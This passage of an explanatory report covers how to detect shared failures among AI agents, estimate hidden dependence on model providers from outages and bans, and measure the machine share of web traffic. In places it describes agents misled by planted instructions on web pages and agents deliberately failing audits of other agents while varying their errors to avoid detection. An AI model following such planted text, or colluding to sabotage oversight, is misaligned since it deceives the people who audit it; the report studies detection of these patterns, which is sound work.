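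| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail when either does | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 0.92 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B (another company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 0.82 |

The two copies of Mistral Small failed on the same 36.3 per cent of tasks. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on only 14.6 per cent. A second copy was therefore of little use as a check on the first.

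Ministral 8B, the model from the same company, fails more often than the first agent, so ρ could not have been above 0.79 even if it had failed on every task that the first agent failed. This makes the table misleading where it seems to show that a model from the same company shares fewer failures than one from another company. The odds ratio, which does not have this ceiling, divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. Its natural logarithm was 6.66 for the same model, 4.88 for the same company and 4.67 for different companies. The last two are too close to tell apart, so the researchers' prediction that a shared company would matter did not hold. They say they chose to emphasise this statistic after seeing the results, although the measure they had planned to use also showed the most dependence for a shared model.

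The handoff complicates the result because bad work from the first agent could have caused the second to fail. In smaller experiments, agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small both failed on about 83 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed, so failures can be strongly dependent without a handoff. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The researchers set the models to vary their output very little, which probably made copies more alike. They also could not fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more or less capable one.

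The agents in *Taxi* ran on four different models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) and judged the same 2,737 security warnings with the same tools. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Each warning was either real or a false alarm, so agents that were wrong about it had to give the same answer, and their agreement is not extra evidence of a shared failure. The shared tools may have caused some of the errors, and so may the warnings themselves, since 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository. Without that repository, all four agents were wrong on 309 warnings, still nearly five times the roughly 65 expected.

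### Allowing for hard tasks

Differences in task difficulty can produce a high correlation between agents' failures even when the agents have nothing in common. Suppose two such agents each fail 5 per cent of easy tasks and 75 per cent of hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, each agent fails 40 per cent overall. They fail together on 0.05² of the easy tasks and 0.75² of the hard ones, or 28 per cent of all tasks, although multiplying their overall failure rates predicts only 16 per cent. This gives a ρ of 0.51. An observer who calculated ρ separately for easy and hard tasks would get 0 for each.

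The tasks came from six generators that may have differed greatly in difficulty, which could explain much of the 0.82 correlation between Mistral Small and Gemma. Such differences are less likely to explain the gap between that pair and the two copies of Mistral Small, because both pairs drew tasks from the same generators. In general, the difference in correlation between pairs that share a model and pairs that do not is better evidence of a shared weakness than the correlation in either group.

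Researchers can also estimate difficulty from how other agents perform. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, sorts tasks into easy, medium and hard for each model according to the other models' results. It then tests whether the separate checks that a model fails in the same run still cluster within each difficulty group. For several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, clustering remained on easy and medium tasks. The same method would work for failures shared by different agents. But if most of the other agents run on the same model, a task that exploits that model's weakness will look hard, and correcting for difficulty will remove the shared failures that the observer is looking for.

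Repeated runs of the same agent can show whether it fails the same tasks each time, which a single run cannot. Rabanser and colleagues note that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Two copies of an agent have a ρ of 0 if each fails a random half of all tasks, and a ρ of 1 if both always fail the same half. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes collecting repeated runs of coding agents to separate random variation from task difficulty and model ability.

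A website owner usually cannot rerun agents or choose their tasks, but can compare them with other visitors. If people also begin to fail at the checkout page at 3 p.m., the page is probably broken. If only agents fail there, the page may be harder for software than for people, and the owner could check whether agents that use different models fail equally often. Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring needs a similar comparison with people. In the simulation, 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If they ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview, but when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case competent human recruiters would have rejected them too.

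### Cascades

In a cascade, failures spread along connections between agents, so changing one agent should affect those that depend on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the first agent's model with the much stronger Grok 4.5. In the main experiment, a second agent running on Mistral Small failed on 37.2 per cent of tasks when it received work from another copy of Mistral Small. When it received work from Grok 4.5, it failed on 5.9 per cent. (The paper compares this with 36.9 per cent, but that figure comes from runs in which Gemma was the second agent.) Most of the second agent's failures therefore depended on what it received.

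Grok 4.5 failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33. The failures may have cascaded from the first agent to the second, or the tasks may have been too hard for both. The improvement when the first agent succeeded is stronger evidence that its result affects the second agent's.

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring a cascade by its depth, radius and amplification, among other things. Suppose an agent publishes a wrong exchange rate, five agents copy it, and two of those each pass it on to three more. The cascade's depth is two, because the error has travelled two steps from its source, and its radius can be expressed as the 11 other agents the error has reached. Amplification is how much the error grows, for example from a 10-euro mistake by the first agent to losses of 4,000 euros. It is also useful to measure the average number of further failures that each failure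 directly causes, which is the counterpart of α/β in a Hawkes process. If this average is 1 or more, the cascade may keep growing until there are no more agents to affect.

The order of events is the easiest evidence to get from outside, but it can mislead. If 100 agents share a faulty tool and use it at different times, they will fail one after another even though no failure spreads between them. A service graph can help by showing whether an agent that failed later had read something written by one that failed earlier. The strongest evidence of spread would be that agents that read a faulty file failed, similar agents that did not read it kept working, and the failures stopped once someone corrected the file. Pan and colleagues add that estimating how often cascades occur requires records of handoffs, sources and independent checks, most of which outsiders do not have.

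### What could cause a shared failure

Once difficulty and chance have become unlikely explanations, several causes remain. Each calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Agents with different operators and tools make the same unusual mistake | Agents on other models, given the same task |
| Shared tool or prompt | Failures begin or end when the tool or prompt changes | Agents on the same model that do not use it |
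| Poisoned input | Agents fail after reading a particular page or file | Similar agents that did not read it |
| Deliberate joint failure | Agents fail at tasks they can do when failure serves some purpose | The same tasks with nothing to gain from failing |

These comparisons need a fairly precise description of each failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight broad categories and classed 264 of them as "incomplete" work. It also grouped the failures by specific descriptions of what went wrong, which spread those 264 across 163 groups. The largest group overall had only 11 failures. Some of these specific errors persisted when the researchers changed the model or the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Such errors are probably not specific to the model or harness that was replaced.

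A website that records only "booking not completed" learns little about the cause, as with the eight broad categories, and even somewhat finer types may not help much. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 6,028 records of agents' work, covering three leading models with two harnesses each. For all three models in both harnesses, the most common failures were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden software tests. Two agents may both get facts wrong without having anything in common, but if they invent the same street address, they probably share a model or a source.

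A poisoned input may not affect every agent that reads it. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents followed planted instructions in about 11 per cent of runs that contained them. At that rate, a malicious page that 1,000 agents read would mislead about 110 of them. If most of the misled agents ran on one model, an observer might blame the model alone, even though the failures required both the model and the page. Checking what the affected agents had read before they failed would reveal the page's role, but the record is likely to be spread over many sites.

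Deliberate joint failure is the hardest to establish, because a shared weakness can look the same. Suppose agents normally complete 95 per cent of audits of a certain kind, but only 40 per cent when the audit concerns another agent. If the audits are otherwise identical, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, and repeated trials can rule out a one-off result. But the agents might all run on a model that handles such audits badly, or whose copies react to them in the same way without any contact. Agents that fail on purpose can also vary their mistakes and fail at different times, so that their errors match less and coincide less often. Their overall completion rate would still drop, but an observer could detect this only by knowing the earlier rate.

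## What provider outages reveal about hidden dependence

Outsiders rarely know which model an agent runs on, but outages at inference providers can show how much of the activity on a site depends on each one. If posting on a forum falls by a quarter whenever OpenAI's service fails and recovers when the service does, about a quarter of the posting probably depends on OpenAI, even if no account has said so. Such an outage is a natural experiment because, without any researcher arranging it, it removes one cause of the activity and leaves most others in place. A shutdown of the forum itself, like Moltbook's, doesn't reveal this dependence because it stops all agents there, whatever model they use.

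Providers fail often enough to make outages a practical way to detect hidden dependence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled an archive of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 175 disruptions at OpenAI (about eight a month) and 303 at Anthropic (about 14 a month) that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours.

### Estimating the dependent share

The observer starts by establishing when the outage began and ended, using the provider's status page, not the activity data. Official times can be inconsistent. In its January availability report, GitHub (2026) gives the start of an outage of Copilot, its coding assistant, as 09:38 in a heading and 09:25 in the text below. One fault can also produce many notices. The Chinese developer Moonshot posted 35 hourly notices during one outage in July 2026, and Wu had to merge 8,189 reports into 5,868 incidents.

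Next, the observer needs a comparison series to estimate what would have happened without the outage. It could be the same activity at the same hour on earlier days, or similar activity that doesn't use the provider. In February, a fault at GitHub's computing provider stopped the Copilot coding agent and many automated jobs. According to GitHub (2026), jobs on machines that customers ran with other providers kept working, so they would make a good comparison.

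The last step is to subtract one change from the other, a method known as difference in differences:

dependent share ≈ fall in the activity − fall in the comparison series

If activity on a platform falls from 100 to 70 during an outage while the comparison series falls from 100 to 95, the dependent share is about 25 per cent, the difference between falls of 30 and 5 per cent. Dividing 70 by 95 instead gives a shortfall of 26 per cent. The two methods give similar results here but diverge when the comparison series changes a lot.

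The calculation assumes that the platform would also have lost 5 per cent if the provider had kept working. An observer can test this by repeating the calculation for hours with no outage. If those hours often give differences of 20 per cent, a result of 25 per cent is weak evidence. The observer also needs to start from the outages. In about one hour in seven, at least one of the 17 model developers in Wu's archive had a disruption of this kind, so anyone who notices a lull and then looks for an outage to explain it will often find one by chance.

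### What makes the estimate too low or too high

An outage understates dependence on a provider when agents switch to another one. Suppose 40 per cent of a platform's activity depends on one provider, but half of those agents switch within minutes of an outage. The platform then loses only 20 per cent of its activity. Many outages are also partial. In the January Copilot outage, an average of 18 per cent of requests failed. If the provider failed at that rate and half of the affected agents switched, the same platform would lose only 3.6 per cent. LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Comparing single with simultaneous failures would give some idea of how much agents switch, because they have fewer alternatives when several providers fail together.

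Queuing work also hides an agent's dependence on a provider. An agent that stops for two hours and catches up by evening leaves the daily total unchanged, so only hourly counts would show the gap. An agent that prepared its posts the day before might leave no gap.

People who use the same provider as an aid raise the estimate. A programmer who can't reach ChatGPT may publish less code that afternoon, and the observer would count the missing code as dependent activity although no agent was involved. The estimate is still correct as a measure of dependence on the provider, but too high as a measure of agents. Labels left by some coding agents would help. Orosz (2026) notes in *The Pulse* that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot add their names to the commits (saved changes to code) they help make. During an Anthropic outage, an observer could compare commits that name Claude Code with commits that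 name no tool. A fall in the unlabelled commits would suggest that people were using Claude in other ways, or that some operators had turned the label off.

The cause of an outage can also bias the estimate. Only about 5 per cent of the status reports in Wu's archive give a cause. Among disruptions of model services with a stated cause, 27 per cent came from a cloud supplier and 19 per cent from overload. A cloud failure may take down the platform along with the AI provider, which makes the estimate too high. This is the main problem with outages at Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare, because so many websites use them that the comparison series may fail as well. Overload can make the estimate too low, because a big news story might send millions of people to ChatGPT and also fill a forum with posts, hiding the drop caused by the outage.

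### Investors during ChatGPT outages

Finance researchers were early users of this method. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US stocks declined when ChatGPT was down. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) puts the fall at about 6 per cent of average volume on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies owned by institutions that trade in and out of shares frequently. It was also larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, which makes sense if investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news.

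In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used the change in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much of the trading in its shares relied on AI. However, eight outages are a small sample for ranking individual companies.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. During outages, trading volume from retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6 per cent and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent. A placebo test found no significant change. According to the paper, these estimates are probably too low if investors switched to other AI tools. Large institutions are even more likely to switch because, as Cheng points out in Lee's article, they usually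 have several tools available.

Neither study measures agents. ChatGPT in 2023 was mostly a chatbot that people consulted, so the missing trades were probably ones people would have made with its help.

Trading volume also doesn't show whether investors were acting alike, but the direction of trades might. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades began to follow AI-generated sentiment about stocks almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that this pattern faded during outages. A study of how far stocks moved together found that the strongest common factor normally explained 17.0 per cent of the variation in their five-minute returns, but only 11.4 per cent during outages. It concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. With only 21 outages, though, a few turbulent comparison days could have raised the normal figure.

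Both papers found that individual trades moved prices less during outages. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading, while in the other paper, He takes it as a sign that the market worked more smoothly without a crowd reacting to the same advice. An outage can show that trading depended on ChatGPT without showing whether its advice was good.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

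On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access in late April. A national ban has an advantage over an outage, because people in neighbouring countries keep their access and can serve as a comparison group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. In the first two business days of the ban, the daily chance of publishing a software release fell by half among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not change clearly, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation.

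A larger study replaced this one a year later and reached a very different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 users, added Spain and used broader measures of output. It found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task). Less experienced users became 8 or 9 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing these users down with faulty answers or distracting them.

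For that group, the formula would give a negative dependent share, which makes no sense as a fraction of activity. The method assumes that losing a tool reduces output, but people or agents may rely heavily on a tool that makes them less productive. The same ban also appears to have halved output, left it unchanged or raised it, depending on how output is measured, so an observer should choose the measure before looking at the data.

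The ban was easy to get around. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy. Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard also remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound. They repeated the calculation for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and found no similar pattern.

It helps to confirm that the people affected did use less AI. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that financial analysts in Italy relied on AI less during the ban. Those analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The end of a ban provides another check, because an unrelated event that coincided with its start is unlikely to reverse on the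 day it ends. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

### Building trading bots and running them

Wu's study separates people who use AI to write software from software that needs AI to run. It concerns trading bots on the Ethereum ledger, many of which profit from price differences between exchanges. The ledger records both the release of a new trading program and every trade that existing programs make. Wu estimated how an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic changed the number of addresses releasing new programs, and separately how trading changed during outage hours at any of the 17 developers:

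| Activity | Ratio to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New trading programs, day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| New trading programs, one day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| New trading programs, two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| New trading programs, three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| All lasting programs, mostly unrelated to trading, day of the outage | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
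| Price-difference trades by running bots, outage hours | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.02 |

The programs unrelated to trading are a useful comparison because they come from the same addresses. Relative to them, releases of new trading programs fell by 28 per cent on the day of the outage, with an interval from 49 per cent to zero. Controlling for cloud failures on the same day barely changed the original estimate. Releases rose on the third day, which suggests that developers were catching up, but the rise made up for only about a quarter of the lost releases, and its interval includes zero.

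An eight-hour outage is long compared with the Anthropic disruptions in the archive, which averaged 2.8 hours. For an outage of that average length, the same model implies a fall of about 13 per cent.

Bots that were already running kept trading because they don't call a language model before each trade. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds, and a winning bot decides in milliseconds, whereas a request to a cloud model takes several seconds. These bots are therefore ordinary automated programs, not AI agents. An agent that calls its model for every step would stop within minutes of an outage, so how quickly activity falls is a clue to the kind of dependence.

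Some bots perform liquidations, repaying part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral. In Wu's main sample, liquidations during outages ran at a quarter of their normal rate. This does not establish that three-quarters of them depended on AI, because liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, and the shortfall did not reliably begin and end with the outages. In a larger sample the rate was 0.51 of normal, with an interval that included no change. Wu leaves the shortfall unexplained.

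The evidence on new programs is also mixed. On Base, a second ledger, the number of programs that traders released directly fell to 0.76 of normal during OpenAI outages. The hourly count of new trading programs there stayed at 1.00 of normal during outages at all 17 developers, which Wu attributes to programs that existing software creates automatically. This explanation is plausible, but a study with so many measures will find some differences by chance.

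### From populations to individual agents

Repeated outages can also help test whether a single agent depends on a provider. Suppose an agent normally acts in 80 per cent of hours but was silent during six separate one-hour outages at the same provider. If its silences were random, the probability of this would be 0.2⁶, or about 6 in 100,000. A search of 100,000 such agents would still find about six by chance. Agents that are inactive at the same time each night could also be silent during the same outages, so an agent's normal activity should be measured at the same hours on other days.

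If a suspicious cluster of accounts goes silent whenever one provider fails, a shared model is a likely explanation for some of their similar behaviour, though the accounts could still have a common operator.

### Model updates and retirements

A model update can expose the same dependence without an outage. When a provider replaces the model behind a name that many agents use, the agents' wording, the services they use most or their typical mistakes may change on the same day. A simultaneous change in agents that seemed unrelated suggests that they share a model.

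Suppose a forum has 1,000 active accounts, and on an ordinary day an observer's test detects a marked change of style in 20 of them. On the day after a model update, it detects 220. The extra 200 suggest that about 20 per cent of the accounts use the updated model. But the forum may have changed its own instructions to agents that day, so the observer should check other sites for the same shift. Several updates give much better evidence than one. If an account has a 2 per cent chance of changing style on any given day, and its changes are independent, the probability that it changes on three chosen dates is 8 in a million.

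*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses difference in differences to study changes in the price and quality of OpenAI's models. It compares unverified reviews with verified ones over seven-day windows, which are short enough that successive changes don't overlap. Verified reviewers can use AI too, so the comparison may understate the effect. The main calculation also treats all changes alike, although a price cut might increase the number of AI-written reviews while a new model might mostly change their style.

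Retirements should produce a less tidy pattern. Providers usually announce in advance when they will withdraw an old model, and careful operators move their agents to a new one on different days before the deadline. Agents whose operators missed the notice fail on the day of the withdrawal, so a burst of failures then would identify only the neglected agents. Updates can also leave some agents undetected, because many providers let operators stay on a fixed version of a model. An agent that did not change on the day of an update may still run on that provider's models.

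## Machine share of web traffic

Outages reveal dependence on one provider, whereas machine share covers automated systems of any kind:

machine share = use by automated systems / total use

A machine share can be interpreted only if the observer states the resource (page requests or bandwidth, for example), the population (whose traffic, where and when) and the classifier (the method for deciding what is automated). InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026) compares a person who visits five websites before buying something with an AI service that examines 5,000. Suppose 1,000 people shop for themselves, one more uses such a service, and each buys one item. The service makes half of the 10,000 visits but only one of the 1,001 purchases, so the machine share is 50 per cent of visits or about 0.1 per cent of purchases.

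### Executing a request and starting it

Several kinds of software contribute to the machine share of web traffic, and they visit sites for different reasons:

| Kind | What it does | What usually starts a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages in bulk to train AI models | The developer's schedule |
| Fetcher | Looks up current facts for an AI assistant's answer | A person's question |
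| Agent | Carries out a task in several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one | A person's instruction or a timer |
| Older bot | Indexes pages for search, checks that a site is working, or sends spam | A fixed program |

These distinctions mostly follow *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026), which takes them from Cloudflare and Fastly, two companies that deliver web pages for site owners. A machine executes every request in the table, but a person starts many of them. If someone asks an assistant for today's train times and it reads four timetables, counting by who executed the requests gives four machine visits, while counting by who started them gives four visits on behalf of a person, who might otherwise have opened the timetables in a browser.

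HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that 31.8 per cent of the AI-driven traffic to the company's customers in 2025 came from ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches pages for its users. Nearly a third of this traffic therefore began with a person's request. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, gives a far lower figure: only 3.66 per cent of AI crawling from July to September 2026 was in response to a user's action. The difference in customers may explain some of the gap, because over 95 per cent of the AI traffic that HUMAN Security saw went to shops, media companies and travel sites, where people often want the latest price or news.

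The categories are also unsettled. HUMAN Security attributes 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers, but its figures for individual bots add up to that total only if they include OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot (19.5 per cent), whose name suggests that it gathers pages for search. Cloudflare recently moved some of its own data from "search" to "training". TechnologyChecker found that this reclassification raised training's share of AI crawling in August 2026 from 40.15 to 48.25 per cent, although the crawling itself had not changed.

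Agents that run on a timer are harder to classify. If an owner sets up an OpenClaw agent in January and it reads a news site every morning until June, a person started the routine but did not ask for any particular visit. An observer could count only visits made within, say, an hour of a person's instruction, but the news site has no record of when the owner last gave one.

### Five published figures

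Rudy Yang points out in Fortune (2026) that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic and that no company sees activity across the whole web. Most of the companies that publish figures also sell something related to bots. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), a post of 30 September, reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is automated and offers site owners tools to control bots and charge them for access. The French group Thales, which published the *2026 Bad Bot Report* (2026), and HUMAN Security both protect websites against bots. TollBit, which published *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site*, runs a paywall for bots. The technology company 51Degrees provided the data in The Media Leader's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026). A commercial interest may influence which count a company puts in its headline,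 though it does not make the count wrong.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | Whose traffic | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 57.5% bots | Requests for web pages | Sites on its network | June 2026 |
| Thales | 53% bots | Observed traffic | Sites and applications it defends | 2025 |
| 51Degrees, in The Media Leader | 13% AI bots | Visits | Sites it works with | Year to May 2026 |
| TollBit | 1 AI visit per 31 human visits | Visits, without other bots | Publishers on its network | Late 2025 |
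| HUMAN Security | 1.7% agents | AI-driven traffic only | Its customers | December 2025 |

In Cloudflare's data, the bot share can vary greatly with the type of request counted. Shrivastava describes the 57.5 per cent as a share of global web requests, but the label in Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public statistics page, is "Share of HTTP requests for HTML pages". An HTML page is the file that tells a browser what to display. For all requests, TechnologyChecker got a bot share of 34.8 per cent in the same month.

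Much of the difference probably arises because a person's browser loads a page and then requests its images, scripts and fonts, which many bots skip. Suppose bots make 575 of every 1,000 page requests and no other requests, while each page that a person opens leads to 1.5 further requests on average. People then make about 1,063 requests, including the 425 for pages, and the bots' share falls from 57.5 to 35 per cent. The September announcement that more than half of traffic was automated also holds only for page requests, since bots made about 40 per cent of all requests that week.

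Cloudflare and Fastly, two networks that count all requests, get similar results. For July to September 2025, Cloudflare put the bot share at 30.1 per cent and Fastly put it at 29 per cent, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026).

The date when bots overtook people is less certain. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced in June 2026 that it had just happened for the first time. Yet TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) reports that non-AI bots alone made half of the page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, about seven percentage points more than people. AI bots made another 4.2 per cent on average. By those figures, bots were already well ahead a year before Prince's announcement, so Cloudflare may have changed its method in between. InfoCom reports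 that Prince called the data a little messy. According to Fortune, Thales puts the crossover in 2023.

Thales put bots at 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before (Williams, 2026, *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says*). TechnologyChecker says such figures are high because security companies see traffic to the login pages and checkouts they defend, where bots concentrate. The bot share also depends on where it is measured. In June 2026, Cloudflare put it at 76.6 per cent of all requests in Singapore, 49.4 per cent in the United States and 11.8 per cent in Mexico. Singapore has many data centres, so its figure reflects where the machines are more than where their operators live.

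### AI bots and agents

The figures for AI bots disagree even more than those for all bots. At 51Degrees, the leading AI bots belonged to Amazon (4.1 per cent of visits) and Meta (2.9 per cent), while OpenAI's made only 0.09 per cent. OpenAI thus accounted for about 0.7 per cent of the AI bot visits that 51Degrees counted, compared with about 69 per cent of AI-driven traffic at HUMAN Security. (One chart in HUMAN Security's report gives 61.9 per cent, but its figures for OpenAI's individual bots add up to 69.1, so two digits may have swapped places.)

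The samples differ. *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (Brooker, 2026) lists telecoms, advertising and finance among the sectors that 51Degrees covers. One company also counts visits, each of which may include many requests. These differences don't seem enough to explain a hundredfold gap, and the two companies may recognise different bots. A site owner who wants to know which AI company to negotiate with would do better to check the site's own logs. The 13 per cent total is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out Google's search crawler, which also collects material for AI.

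TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports one AI visit for every 31 human visits, or 3.1 per cent of the two combined. At the start of 2025, the ratio was one to 200, or 0.5 per cent. The ratio also rises when human visits fall. Digiday reports that human visits to TollBit's publishers rose 1 per cent in the third quarter and fell 5 per cent in the fourth, while the ratio went from one AI visit per 50 human visits to one per 31. That is a rise of 61 per cent in the ratio, but AI visits rose by only about 55 per cent.

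HUMAN Security's figure is the only one of the five that isolates agents. It puts them at 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic, which is easy to misread as a share of all traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), the company's chief executive says that about 2 per cent of observed online traffic was agentic. The two figures can't both be right for the same period, because AI-driven traffic would then be 118 per cent of all traffic. He may have rounded the 1.7 per cent and given the wrong denominator, or he may have had a later month in mind.

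Dark Visitors' *2025 Year In Review* puts bots at about 40 per cent of visits to the average website and AI-related bots at 29 per cent of those, so AI-related bots made about 12 per cent of all visits. If agents made 1.7 per cent of those AI-related visits, they made about 0.2 per cent of all visits at the end of 2025. This estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude, because the two companies have different customers and count different things. It may also be out of date, since HUMAN Security found that agentic traffic grew about 80-fold during the previous year, though from a very low base.

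### Costly requests at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, found that bots made about 35 per cent of page views on its sites but at least 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*).

The difference comes from caching. When someone opens an article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy for the next reader. People tend to read the same popular articles, so the nearby data centre can usually serve them with few resources. Crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and requests for those pages have to travel to one of the foundation's main data centres.

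If the requests that go to a main data centre are all page views, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to go to one. For example, bots might make 3,500 of 10,000 page views. If 20 per cent of bots' views and 5.8 per cent of people's views go to a main data centre, it handles 700 requests from bots and 377 from people, so bots make 65 per cent of its requests. An engineer planning capacity for the main data centres needs this percentage, while someone who wants to know how many people read Wikipedia needs the number of page views with bots excluded.

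Measuring traffic by bandwidth would give a different machine share. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which caused no trouble. But enough people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan to double the Wikimedia Foundation's normal network traffic. Mueller and colleagues report that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs, but they do not give the machine share of that bandwidth.

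The classifier behind the 65 per cent was fairly simple. The engineers noticed that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code that a web page sends to a browser, as an ordinary browser would. A bot that drives a real browser would pass this test, which is one reason to treat 65 per cent as a minimum. But a few people turn JavaScript off, and the test would count them as bots.

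A site's choices can also affect the share. In a comment below the article, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files one by one. Mueller replied that bots also crawl text that is available in bulk, and that the 65 per cent covers all of the foundation's sites.

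### Correcting for misclassification

Every classifier mistakes some people for bots and some bots for people. Let s be the true machine share, d the detection rate (the fraction of automated requests that the classifier labels automated) and f the false-positive rate (the fraction of human requests that it labels automated). The observed share is then

observed share = s × d + (1 − s) × f

Solving for s gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

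true share = (observed share − f) / (d − f)

Cloudflare's 57.5 per cent could mean several things, depending on error rates that are invented here for illustration:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | True share when 57.5% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 61.8% |
| 15% | 95% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 95% | 50.0% |

In the first row, missed bots outnumber the people labelled as bots, so the observed share is too low. In the other two rows it is too high, and in the last row bots and people each make up exactly half. Whether bots are in the majority can therefore depend on error rates that the headlines leave out.

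A site owner can estimate f by checking how the classifier labels known people, such as staff working from home, and estimate d by sending test bots to the site. The estimate of d will probably be too high, because a test bot that does not try to hide is easier to catch than one built to avoid detection. The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for the whole population. If people in one country use an unusual browser that the classifier often mistakes for a bot, that country needs its own f.

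The correction is much less reliable for agents because they are rare. Suppose agents make 0.2 per cent of requests, and a classifier catches 60 per cent of them but also flags 0.5 per cent of everything else. The measured share would be 0.62 per cent, about three times the true value, and about four-fifths of the flagged requests would not come from agents. If the owner believed the false-positive rate f was 0.6 per cent instead of 0.5, the corrected share would fall from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent, and a slightly higher f would make it negative.

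### Sudden changes in the classifier

A trend is more reliable than a single figure if the error rates stay constant. With the rates in the table's first row, each point of change in the observed share corresponds to 1.2 points in the true share. But error rates sometimes change. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's bot share of all requests rose from 37.6 to 39.6 per cent, and it was still about 39.7 per cent on 1 October. TechnologyChecker found that the share rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. It suspects a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated, because bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to become more active on the same day. With a true share of 43.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an increase in the detection rate from 80 to about 84.5 per cent would produce the whole rise.

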